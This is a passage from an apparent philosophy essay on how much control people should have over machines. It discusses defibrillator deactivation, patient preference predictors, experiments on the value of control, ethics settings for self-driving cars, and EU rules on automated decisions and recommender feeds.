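This depends on how other people react. If a sick grandmother's family would never ask her to justify herself, the option may do her no harm, though she might still worry about what they were thinking. Nobody has to justify the brightness of their phone's screen. But some controls on ordinary devices do work like the dinner invitation. Before phones could share their location, a woman could go out for the afternoon without having to choose whether her husband could see where she was. Now a jealous husband can ask why she has turned location sharing off. She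 might be better off with a phone that could not share its location than with one that gave her the choice.

Giving people control over a machine can also shift responsibility to them. According to *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Scanlon uses the value of choice to explain both why people should have certain opportunities and why others may sometimes let them bear the resulting burdens. A manufacturer that adds a settings menu may therefore also give itself the excuse that the customer chose the setting that caused a problem. That excuse is weak if the customer didn't understand the menu or had too little time to read it.

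Velleman doesn't think such harms always justify withholding a choice. He accepts that patients may refuse treatment, even when this amounts to the option to end their lives, because doctors must not drug or puncture people against their will. If having that option harms some patients, he thinks we have to tolerate the harm. So his argument counts against adding options that nobody was owed, but much less against giving people a way to refuse what a machine does to their bodies.

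### Off switches, vetoes and other controls

"Control" can mean several things, and a user who needs one kind may get little benefit from another.

| Form of control | What it protects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | The user's authority to refuse the machine altogether | She depends on the machine or can't reach the switch |
| Veto over one action | Her authority to refuse that action and keep the rest | The machine acts faster than she can |
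| Advance setting | Her decision about situations in which she won't be able to decide | The situation differs from the one she imagined |
| Consent each time | Her decision in the light of the latest facts | The requests are so frequent that she stops reading them |
| Later challenge | Her standing to demand reasons and have mistakes corrected | Nobody can undo the damage |

Asking users for consent each time often gives them very little control, even though it seems to give them the most. Scanlon, in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, imagines someone rushing to meet a deadline when a message she can't dismiss tells her to install an update. She has no time to read the terms and conditions, so she clicks "Agree". She has made a choice, but under conditions so bad that it hardly reflects what she wants. A single setting, chosen in advance when she isn't rushed, might give her more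 control over her computer than many such requests.

An off switch can also be less useful than it seems. If a landlord fits an electronic lock to a tenant's front door, the tenant can switch it off, but then he can't lock his door. He wants a say over who else can open the door, which the off switch doesn't give him.

### The implanted defibrillator

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and gives it an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, describes a fictional patient, Jane, based on first-person accounts of living with an ICD. Three years after her operation, Jane feels lightheaded in a meeting at work, then feels something like a horse kicking her in the chest. The ICD delivers seven series of shocks. Her doctors tell her that it performed perfectly and saved her life.

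The same device can be a torment near the end of life. Foley's *Toward a Less Painful Death* recounts a nurse practitioner's report of a man in home hospice care who received 33 shocks as he lay dying in his wife's arms. The device reportedly got so hot that it burned through his skin. A clinician could have switched it off beforehand, but apparently nobody had discussed this with him.

Millar argues that an ICD is a *moral proxy*, something that answers a moral question on another's behalf. Whether to resuscitate a dying patient is a moral question. Without an ICD, paramedics would have to answer it, and they could learn what the patient wanted from an order not to resuscitate. An ICD in effect answers "yes" every time if it is active and "no" if it is inactive. The device doesn't have to think or understand anything to do this. Millar says an ideal human proxy makes no decisions either,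 since the proxy's job is only to pass on what the patient would want.

The comparison shows that an ICD's setting reflects someone's decision, even if nobody at the bedside makes one. The decision is the patient's if she chose the setting, and the hospital's or the manufacturer's if the hospital left the device on by default. But an ICD is a much worse proxy than an attentive daughter because it can't distinguish an emergency at work from the last hour of a terminal illness, so someone has to change its setting when the patient's situation changes.

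Investigators read the records stored in the implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) of patients who had died. Of these patients, 52 percent had do-not-resuscitate orders, and in about half of those cases the ICD could still deliver shocks an hour before death. This suggests that many hospitals record a decision about resuscitation without asking about the ICD. It doesn't show how many patients were treated against their wishes, since a patient might refuse chest compressions and still want the ICD.

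A competent patient should decide when to switch off the shocks from her implanted defibrillator (ICD). Deactivation closely resembles switching off Ms B's ventilator, although the Catholic Health Association's *Implantable cardiac devices at life's end* notes that some people regard it as assisted suicide or euthanasia. In both cases, the patient withdraws her consent to a treatment that is already acting on her body. Because the ICD acts on her body, the patient's claim to have it switched off doesn't depend on showing that more choice is generally good for people.

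Removing the device is a harder case than switching off its shocks, because removal requires surgery and a surgeon may have reasons of her own to hesitate. Pullman and Hodgkinson's *The Curious Case of the De-ICD* describes a patient who asked for his ICD to be taken out, although his doctors told him that it had saved his life at least twice and that without it he would almost certainly suffer a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. He was competent, but the ethics consultation still took more than eight months.

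Jane cannot switch off her ICD herself. Millar thinks designers should give patients direct control over such settings whenever reasonably possible. He considers the objection that patients might turn the device off by accident, in haste or while confused. He agrees that designers must guard against accidents, but thinks the objection easily becomes paternalistic if it assumes that patients can't be trusted with their own lives. In his view, putting a gatekeeper between a patient and her device may be as bad as putting one between her and a human proxy.

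Millar may be asking for the wrong form of control. A switch on the bedside table would expose Jane to the cashier's problem, because a greedy relative could press her to use it. It would also make every day she left the ICD on look like a decision she had to justify. Ms B could not turn off her ventilator herself. The hospital wronged her by refusing to do it when she asked, and would not have wronged her in this way if a doctor had turned it off that afternoon. Jane has the authority that matters if she can call a number at any hour and have someone check that she understands and then deactivate the device that day. But if she has to wait weeks for an appointment with a reluctant cardiologist, Millar is right that the device's design has put her in someone else's power.

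Informed consent would also require that the patient be able to understand what she is agreeing to, agree voluntarily, have a reasonably full set of options, and be able to change her mind later. For an ICD, this means telling her at the start that it may shock her while she is dying and that a clinician can turn off the shocks without surgery. Her doctors should raise the matter again if she becomes terminally ill or asks for a do-not-resuscitate order, since few people think about their deaths in much detail while recovering from an operation.

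*The Heart of the Matter*, by Burton, Clayville and colleagues, describes a patient for whom even this may not be enough. Joe has an ICD, a do-not-resuscitate order and early-stage dementia. His cardiologist tells him that restarting his heart would be very painful and that it would probably keep failing. Joe asks for the ICD to be turned off at his next visit, but neither his doctor nor his wife is sure that he has understood, and at home he changes his mind. Should the cardiologist remind him of his request?

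She should, because he may have forgotten it, and she should explain the choice again and see what he says. His change of mind doesn't prove that he can't decide, since plenty of people without dementia would waver over this. If he can't weigh the matter even with help, his earlier order is good evidence of what he wanted, but it doesn't settle the question, because he may have been thinking of strangers pounding on his chest and not of a device he already had.

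### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient can no longer decide and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted, but relatives are often wrong. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies. In most of them, patients answered questions about hypothetical treatments and their relatives tried to guess the answers. Overall, the relatives were right 68 percent of the time.

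Annette Rid and Wendler have proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a program that would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version, which would adapt a large language model to an individual using material such as her writings and medical records. Millar also speculates that well-designed devices might be closer to ideal proxies than people are, because a daughter may confuse her mother's wishes with her own.

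Suppose such a program correctly predicts that Rosa, who is unconscious, would refuse a ventilator. Do her doctors respect her autonomy if they follow the prediction? In Enoch's terms, a correct prediction can spare Rosa alienation, because her treatment fits her values, but it can't give her sovereignty, because she never made the decision the program predicted.

Like Enoch's surgeon, a doctor who could still ask Rosa would have to ask her, even if the program was 95 percent accurate. Once she can't speak, her relatives can only guess too. It would then be strange to prefer a worse guess just because a human made it, unless Rosa would have preferred that herself. Many people might want their husband to decide because he is their husband, and accept that he will sometimes get it wrong.

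The reasons behind the prediction may matter too. The program might predict Rosa's refusal solely from the fact that most women her age in her town refuse. That evidence can be accurate, but it doesn't take into account anything Rosa herself believed. Relying on her letters about her mother's death would come closer to treating her as someone with her own reasons, though the letters might reflect a mood she later got over.

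Rosa could avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance whether doctors should use a predictor, and whether her husband may overrule it. Doctors who follow the predictor carry out her decision if she appointed it as her proxy while she understood what it does. If the hospital instead adopted it for everyone without asking, they are acting at best on a well-informed guess about what she would want.

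### How much people will pay for control

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tried to measure how much people value making a decision apart from what they gain by it. Participants played in pairs. One player had the right to choose between two projects that would pay them both, though each player preferred a different one. She could keep this right or give it up, and she stated the least effort the other player would have to put into the project before she would give up control. More effort made the project more likely to succeed. From her answers, the researchers identified two gambles that she treated as equally good, one with control and one without.

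Later, the same participants valued both gambles as plain lotteries that involved no decisions. On average, they valued the gamble they had demanded in exchange for control about 17 percent more highly than the other. They would have valued the two equally if they had cared only about money, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge.

David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found something similar in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants could bet that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Based on their own estimates of who was more likely to be right, they would have made the most money by betting on themselves 56.4 percent of the time. They did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control. Scanlon's demonstrative value may partly explain this, since winning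 by one's own knowledge is more satisfying than winning by someone else's.

Both experiments involved modest sums and handing control to another person. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied whether people would rely on an algorithm. They paid participants to forecast students' scores on a standardised maths test, and let them choose between their own judgment and a statistical model that was usually better but far from perfect. When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76 percent did.

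In a second experiment, the amount of control made little difference. About 70 percent of people chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by ten percentiles, five, or only two, compared with 47 percent of those who could not adjust them at all. People evidently wanted some say, but even a two-percentile adjustment, which barely changes a forecast, was enough to make them accept the model.

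Control over a machine can also change how people behave. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked participants to report die rolls and paid more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three quarters when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. Others used a dial that ran from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, and fewer than one in five of them asked for full honesty. The dial gave users control over a moral choice, but it also made that choice easier to avoid thinking about, because they could profit from lies without telling the machine to lie.

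We should be careful about inferring a right to control from the fact that people like having it. The experiments show that many people value control for its own sake, which strengthens the case that they have an interest in it. But an interest grounds a right only if it is important enough to put others under a duty, and people will pay for many things that nobody owes them. In Bartling, Fehr and Herz's game, the player in charge also chose the project that determined her partner's earnings, and her wish to keep that power doesn't show that she was entitled to it.

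The inference also fails in the other direction. A patient might be so unconcerned about her implanted defibrillator that she would pay nothing for control over it. If she later told the hospital to turn off the shocks, it would still have to do so.

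## Who should choose how a self-driving car behaves

A patient may have her defibrillator's shocks switched off because the device acts on her body. A self-driving car also acts on its passenger's body, but it can kill people outside it who never agreed to the risk. In Millar's *tunnel problem*, you are alone in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a tunnel, when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, Millar argues that who should decide matters as much ethically as what the car should do.

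Giving you an override wouldn't solve the problem because, as noted on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, you may not have time to react. Somebody has to decide in advance, and Millar thinks it should be the user. He compares the choice to medicine, where a doctor may not operate on a competent patient without her consent, even to save her life. Likewise, he thinks, an engineer should not decide for you whether you would die to save a child.

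The analogy works well for someone who would rather die than kill the child, since a car that saved him anyway would force a rescue on him. It works less well for someone who wants the car to save him at the child's expense, because a patient may refuse a ventilator but may not have one taken from another patient.

### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes how a personal ethics setting could work, using a knob with three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always puts its passengers first. In impartial mode, it gives every life equal importance, so it usually saves the greater number. A father might turn the knob towards egoistic when his daughter was on board. If only people outside the car were in danger, the car would minimise deaths at any setting.

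Since a car can seldom be certain who will die, the paper also describes a continuous dial. The passenger gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and a stranger's life gets the remainder. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the probability of killing the person endangered by the weight given to that person's life, then chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

Suppose she gives herself 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a stranger in the road. Swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90 percent chance of killing him.

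- Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
- Going straight on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The car swerves, although she values her life one and a half times as much as his. If going straight on had only a 70 percent chance of killing him, it would score 0.28, and the car would go straight on. An impartial car, which weights both lives at 0.5, would still swerve, because swerving would score 0.25 and going straight on would score 0.35.

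More extreme settings have ugly results. Suppose a passenger values his life 99 times as much as a stranger's, and swerving has a 2 percent chance of killing him while going straight is certain to kill the stranger. The weighted expected harm is 0.0198 for swerving and 0.01 for going straight, so the car kills the stranger, although swerving would very probably have killed nobody. Contissa and colleagues think the law would have to limit how selfish a setting may be. They would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable if the knob allowed an illegal choice.

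Even a rider who picks the impartial setting leaves some moral choices to the manufacturer. Suppose going straight on has a 90 percent chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60 percent chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight on, because the expected number of deaths is 0.9 rather than 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a different rule, inspired by Rawls, which minimises the harm to whoever would fare worst. A car following this rule would swerve, because the highest risk anyone faces would then be 60 percent rather than 90. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people she would be would have a 22.5 percent chance of dying if the car went straight on and a 45 percent chance if it swerved. Both rules are impartial, so a rider who sees only the word "impartial"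 on a menu can't tell which one she is choosing.

Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mainly on legal grounds. Many legal systems allow a defence of *necessity* to someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger that he did not cause. A driver who saves himself by hitting pedestrians may be able to use it. A programmer who makes the same choice months earlier probably can't, at least if the car kills several people to save one, because he is in no danger himself. A passenger who sets the knob is also choosing in advance, but her own life is at stake, so Contissa and colleagues think the defence could sometimes cover her, though she might still have to pay compensation. This gives manufacturers a reason to like the knob, but it doesn't show that users have a right to it, because the law may excuse people for saving themselves in an emergency without entitling them to plan it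 in advance.

### Why everyone might choose the selfish setting

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that a mandatory setting would be better even for the drivers who lose the choice. They think personal settings would create a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had done so.

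Two hypothetical drivers, Ines and Tom, each choose whether their car minimises total harm or protects its own passenger. The table gives invented figures for each driver's risk, in deaths per million drivers.

| | Tom's car minimises harm | Tom's car protects Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines's car minimises harm** | Ines 10, Tom 10 | Ines 18, Tom 7 |
| **Ines's car protects Ines** | Ines 7, Tom 18 | Ines 15, Tom 15 |

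If Tom's car minimises harm, Ines can lower her risk from 10 to 7 by choosing the selfish setting. If Tom's car protects Tom, she can lower it from 18 to 15. So she is safer with the selfish setting whatever Tom does, and Tom can reason in the same way about her. They both choose it and each face a risk of 15, when they would each have faced 10 if both cars minimised harm.

Gogoll and Müller's example has three people in two cars, two in one and one in the other. According to a classroom summary by Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, the expected number of deaths is 1 with a harm-minimising setting and 1.5 with selfish settings. Suppose only the people in one of the cars can survive. A harm-minimising car always sacrifices the person travelling alone. A selfish car saves its own occupants, so if each car is equally likely to determine the outcome, the crash kills one person half the time and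 two people the other half. Someone equally likely to be in any of the three seats has a one-in-three chance of dying with the harm-minimising setting and a one-in-two chance with selfish settings.

Gogoll and Müller think that even people who started out with the moral setting would eventually switch to the selfish one, because they would notice selfish drivers taking advantage of them. The two therefore want governments to impose one standard on manufacturers, which they sum up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" A driver could welcome this law for selfish reasons, since it would restrain everyone else as well.

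The result depends on several assumptions, including that drivers care much more about themselves than about others. In the invented figures, the selfish setting lowers Ines's risk by 3 in a million and raises Tom's by 8 in a million, whichever setting Tom has. She would therefore choose it only if she thought his death less than three-eighths as bad as her own.

Another assumption is that everyone can expect to be on both sides of the choice. People who usually travel alone have less to gain from a rule that saves the fuller car. A pedestrian who never rides in a car has no setting to choose, so she isn't in a dilemma with anybody. Selfish settings only make the road more dangerous for her. That gives her an excellent reason to want a mandatory setting, but she would be making a claim against the drivers rather than a bargain with them.

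The argument also assumes that nothing else discourages the selfish choice. Contissa and colleagues suggest that insurers should charge more for selfish settings because these increase the danger to others. If Ines disliked the extra premium more than an added risk of 3 in a million, she would choose to minimise harm without any mandate. Higher premiums would leave the decision with her, but they would also let rich passengers buy priority over poor pedestrians.

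Finally, the mandate mustn't do more harm than it prevents. If crashes that force such a choice were so rare that the setting changed anyone's risk by only 3 in a billion, the dilemma would have the same structure but governments would have little reason to act on it. A mandate might even lead to more deaths if it kept people from buying safer cars.

### What people say they want

The best-known evidence about that last danger comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, a 2016 paper by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. In 2015 they ran six online surveys with 1,928 people in the United States. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the paper with notes.

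In one study, 76 percent of 182 participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, with 451 participants, only 23 percent on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. So most people thought that whether a car should sacrifice its passenger depended on how many pedestrians it would save.

Bonnefon and colleagues then asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a relative, and to rate how likely they were to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers, but 19 for a car that minimised casualties when participants imagined it sacrificing them and a family member. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points between algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points both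 for how moral it was and for how comfortable participants were with other people having it, but 33 when they considered buying it themselves.

This is what we would expect from Gogoll and Müller's argument. But the surveys also suggest that their solution could backfire. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the government did not regulate these choices, and 21 if it required cars to minimise casualties. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that made people put off buying them could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

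Bonnefon and colleagues warn that these attitudes may not last, because the public has only begun to consider the issue. Participants were also judging cars they couldn't yet buy and crashes whose outcome was certain. People may be more generous when they consider risks instead of certain deaths. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel used interactive pictures of traffic situations and found that participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The social dilemma may therefore be milder in ordinary traffic than in the tunnel.

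Polls have also asked about the tunnel problem itself. With Millar's help, the Open Roboethics initiative's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* put it to readers, and 64 percent wanted the car to go straight on and kill the child. On who should decide, the philosopher Patrick Lin, in IEET's *Here’s a Terrible Idea*, cites a survey in which 44 percent preferred a personal setting and only 12 percent wanted the manufacturer to decide. Lawmakers had considerable support among readers aged 44 or younger, but none among older ones, according to Moon, Millar and colleagues, in *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?*

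Readers who choose to answer an online poll may not be typical of other people. The tunnel problem also casts all of them as the passenger. If it had cast them as the child's mother, they might have been less keen to leave the decision to the passenger.

### Cars without an ethics setting

A third answer is that nobody should choose. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no rules that let them choose one human life over another.

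He objects to personal settings partly because most people would use them selfishly, which would cost lives. He also thinks that a passenger who sets his car to sacrifice strangers treats them merely as means, like a plane-crash survivor on a desert island who kills a sleeping companion and eats him. But the survivor needs his companion's body, while the passenger in the tunnel doesn't need the child and would be much better off if she weren't there. A better objection is that the passenger transfers a deadly risk to the child without her consent.

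Bracanović argues against mandatory settings because they take a life-or-death decision away from individuals and would frighten people. He compares them to the *survival lottery* imagined by the philosopher John Harris, in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them to save two or more others with their organs. The lottery might improve everyone's chances of survival, but most people would find it terrifying. The comparison is fair if a car swerves onto a pavement and kills a bystander who had been in no danger. It is much less fair if the car has to hit one of two people already in its path, because the lottery's victims were in no danger until they were picked.

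Bracanović concedes that mandatory settings would lead to fewer deaths than either alternative, but he thinks the moral damage they do outweighs this advantage, just as most people reject torture even when it might save lives.

A car without an ethics setting still has to do something. If its only rule is to brake hard and stay in its lane, the risk falls on people in front of it rather than people on the pavement. Krügel makes a similar point about ordinary driving, in which cars distribute risks among road users whether or not anyone intends it. A car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic, and its designers can't avoid such choices by programming it to brake. So in practice, Bracanović's proposal is a mandatory setting that doesn't compare lives. It might still be the best setting, because people can predict what the car will do and can't complain that somebody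 ranked their life below another person's.

### Germany's rules

Bracanović draws on a 2017 report by an ethics commission that Germany's transport minister appointed. The commission objected that, under state-imposed settings, people would "no longer be autonomous but heteronomous" in life-or-death situations, meaning that they would live by someone else's rule. It also thought the state would act "in a very paternalistic manner" by prescribing the correct ethical choice.

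Paternalism is an odd charge here, because a rule that sacrifices a passenger to save three pedestrians isn't for the passenger's own good. If Gogoll and Müller are right, the rule makes each driver safer overall, but it doesn't overrule a driver's judgment about her own good if she wants it in order to restrain everyone else. The commission's first objection is stronger because it applies to anyone who would have chosen differently, whatever the rule's purpose.

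The commission proposed its own limits on what cars may do and rejected sacrificing one person to save several others. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, the guidelines also require designers to prevent critical situations, including dilemmas. That is good advice, but it leaves open what the car should do when prevention fails.

Under another guideline, people involved in creating the risks of travel must not sacrifice those who are not. The Petrie-Flom Center asks whether passengers are always involved. If they are, cars would have to put pedestrians first, which many buyers would dislike. The idea behind the guideline still seems right to me. The passenger decided to bring a tonne and a half of metal onto the road, so it is reasonable for her to bear more of the danger than someone walking to the shops.

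In 2021 Germany passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in approved areas. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* considers the law as a possible model for regulation. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid all harm, it must give the highest priority to protecting human life, so it should hit a parked van rather than a person. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

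This makes part of the setting mandatory and rules out the racist and sexist settings that Soltanzadeh and colleagues would let regulators forbid. But it doesn't specify whether one passenger should die to save three pedestrians, and being a passenger doesn't seem to be a personal characteristic the way age or sex is. The act imposes duties on manufacturers, vehicle owners and the people who supervise the vehicles remotely, but gives passengers no say in how the car resolves a dilemma.

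### What the user may decide about a crash

The argument for user control assumes that how a car handles a failure is a decision about the user's own life. In the tunnel case, it is, but it is equally a decision about the child's life. The nurse could turn down the family shop because her parents had no claim to her working life, but the child has a claim against anyone killing her to save themselves. The passenger also has a strong claim not to be killed, so it would be strange if either of them could decide for both.

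Soltanzadeh and colleagues partly recognise this, since they would let regulators ban racist settings to protect other people. But they would allow a setting that always protects the passengers, and the same reasoning seems to count against it. Such a setting could kill more people than a racist one, because far more users would choose it. A racist setting also denies its victims' equal status, which is a good reason to ban it, but people who die because a car protected its passengers have lost just as much.

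The user has authority over part of the decision, because she may accept more danger for herself. If the standard setting is impartial and she wants her car to favour pedestrians, they have no reason to object. This suggests a knob that turns only from the standard setting towards altruism. Millar's analogy with refusing treatment supports such a knob, since the knob lets her refuse only her own protection.

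A rider couldn't use even a one-way knob when other people were in the car, unless they agreed. Doug Fulop shared his Waymo with two other passengers, and none of them had the authority to sacrifice the others. A rider might also feel obliged to turn the knob, for the reasons that worried Velleman about the right to die. Once riders can volunteer to die for strangers, one who survives a crash may have to explain to a dead cyclist's family why she didn't volunteer.

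In *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, Formosa (2022) defends a compromise in which regulators mandate the default settings and users have limited control over them. The argument draws on the kind of research behind nudges. Users could be given a one-way knob, or a menu that allows anything except extremely selfish or discriminatory settings. Either way, many people would never change the default, so the officials who choose it may affect more crashes than all the users who adjust it.

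### Routes, speed and comfort

Most riders will never face anything like the tunnel problem, but every trip involves decisions about where to go, how fast, and how smoothly. Users have a better claim to make many of these decisions. If a passenger wants gentle braking because she gets carsick, her choice hardly affects anyone else. If she prefers the coast road to the motorway, the people who live along the coast road have some claim to quiet, but one more car on a public road doesn't violate that claim. A city might still override her route to let an ambulance through or to close a street outside a school, but this would limit her choice only slightly.

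A car can support people's autonomy without letting them make the driving decisions. In *Autonomy and Automation*, Fossa (2022) finds two ideas of autonomy in a European expert report from 2020: control over driving decisions, and the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. Sharing control between driver and machine suits the first, but full automation suits the second, because it lets people travel who can't drive and lets everyone else use their travel time for other things.

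A car with no steering wheel gives a man who has lost his sight no control over steering, but it may let him visit his sister, take a job in another town and leave a party when he likes. These decisions shape his life much more than changing lanes did. He still needs some control over the car, including where it goes and where it stops, but mostly so that he can carry out those larger decisions. Losing control over steering may be more serious for someone who loves driving.

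Speed is a harder case because it affects everybody nearby. Since July 2024, the European Union's General Safety Regulation has required all new cars to include *intelligent speed assistance*, which detects the speed limit and, when the car exceeds it, warns the driver or makes the accelerator push back against the driver's foot. Drivers must still be able to go faster than the system suggests and to switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

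This leaves the driver with the final say over the machine, which the American seat-belt interlock did not. It doesn't give him a right to speed, since the limit still applies and the police can still fine him. But he may need to exceed a limit because the car has misread a sign, or to get out of a lorry's way. So it can make sense to let people control a machine even when they have no right to make some of the choices that control allows. This reasoning is harder to apply to a robotaxi, where nobody is at the wheel to judge an emergency.

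Some manufacturers already let users choose how a car drives. Many ordinary cars have comfort and sport modes, and adaptive cruise control commonly lets drivers set the distance to the car ahead. According to Sandy Times' *Would you trust a car with no steering wheel?*, by 2025 well over a third of new cars sold worldwide could control both steering and speed while the driver remained responsible. In late 2025 Tesla's supervised system offered several driving profiles, from a slow one called Sloth to Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information about Mad Max and stressed that the human driver was responsible for obeying traffic laws.

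A driving profile such as Mad Max is partly an ethics setting, though drivers may think of it as a matter of taste. If it saves its user four minutes by squeezing into smaller gaps, people in neighbouring cars bear some of the risk. The added danger on each trip may be tiny, but the profile affects every trip, while a dilemma like the tunnel problem may never come up. Regulators who worry about selfish settings should probably look at following distances and lane changes before trolley problems. They could let users choose freely among styles that are about equally safe for others, and forbid the rest.

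Robotaxi passengers have had much less control. Fulop could not take the wheel of his Waymo, and Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger who dislikes how a robotaxi drives can take another taxi in San Francisco at noon, but can't easily do so while someone is punching the car's windows.

The child in the tunnel problem trips, but the man attacking Fulop's Waymo created the danger himself and could end it by walking away, which strengthens Fulop's case. The attacker still has a claim not to be run over, but his claim that the car not move at all is weak, and a passenger could reasonably choose a setting that made the car creep away from him at walking pace. Waymo could reasonably answer that its software might mistake a man asking for help, or a drunk leaning on the bonnet, for an attacker. If the car can't tell them apart, Fulop's setting could injure someone who had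 done nothing wrong. A remote operator watching through the cameras might be able to tell, and then Waymo would need a different reason for refusing to move the car when Fulop asked.

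## AI services that rank, refuse and act for their users

Chatbots and search engines don't act on anyone's body and can't run anyone over. So the clearest reason for giving users control, a patient's authority over her own body in the defibrillator case, usually doesn't apply to AI services. Neither does the clearest reason for limiting that control, the danger to someone else in the case of the child in the tunnel. Whether a service takes a decision away from someone depends on what it decides and who had the authority to decide that before. The answer varies with whether the service chooses what a person sees, declines to help her, or acts in her name.

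### What a person is shown

Hana is looking for work. A website has 4,000 vacancies that might suit her and shows twenty on the first page. It has to list the vacancies in some order, and any order will make her more likely to apply for some jobs than others. But she still decides where to apply. She never had authority over the order of the website's list, any more than a customer decides how a bookshop arranges its tables.

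The mail program that hid Nora's job offer differed from a ranking because somebody had written to her. Still, a ranking can come close to hiding an option. If the website puts every engineering job on page ninety because women like Hana seldom click on them, she may never learn that those jobs exist. She then has fewer options in a decision that shapes her life, and she can't complain because she doesn't know what she missed.

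Suppose Hana applies for a job at a firm whose software scores applications and rejects hers overnight. This affects her much more than the order of a list, but it doesn't take a decision away from her, because the firm always had the authority to decide whom to hire. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a different kind of protection, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble mentions automatic refusals of online credit and recruitment without human intervention.

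Under Article 22's three exceptions, a company may rely on such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her get a human to intervene, give her point of view, and contest the decision. These safeguards require someone to listen to Hana and answer for the result, but they don't let her decide whether she gets the job, so they are closer to respect for her than to control over the outcome.

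Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a loophole. A recruiter could approve two hundred automatic rejections in a morning and claim that a human had made each one. European data-protection authorities say that such token involvement doesn't count. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That makes it harder for the agency and the lender to each claim that the other made the decision.

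Article 22 seldom covers the order of posts on social media, because one feed rarely affects anyone as much as losing a job does. The Digital Services Act does cover it. Its Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to explain in plain language the main factors that determine what they recommend, and any options users have for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

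Users can therefore refuse a ranking based on profiling, but they can't write their own, and a smaller platform that offers only one ranking satisfies Article 27 by explaining it. Refusing can also be hard in practice. After the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company in October 2025 to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of an unprofiled feed. Until then, the apps had switched back to the profiled feed when people closed them or moved to another section. A setting that resets several times a day gives people very little control. Neither article requires platforms to publish how many users choose the alternative.

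During the 2020 US election campaign, before the act, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users from a personalised feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, which helps explain why a company might not advertise the option. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed. So turning off personalised ranking doesn't automatically show people more of what they value, and someone who wants news of her friends may get less of it.

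Many people may also not want to manage such controls. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed in their ethical features. The largest group, 47 percent of participants, showed no preference for any of eleven ethical principles except responsibility. Freedom and autonomy was one of the eleven, but on average people favoured privacy, fairness and transparency. Carroll and colleagues take the size of the indifferent group as a reason for better oversight. It is also a reason to care about defaults, because controls that users must set themselves won't protect the people who ignore them.

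### What an assistant will not help with

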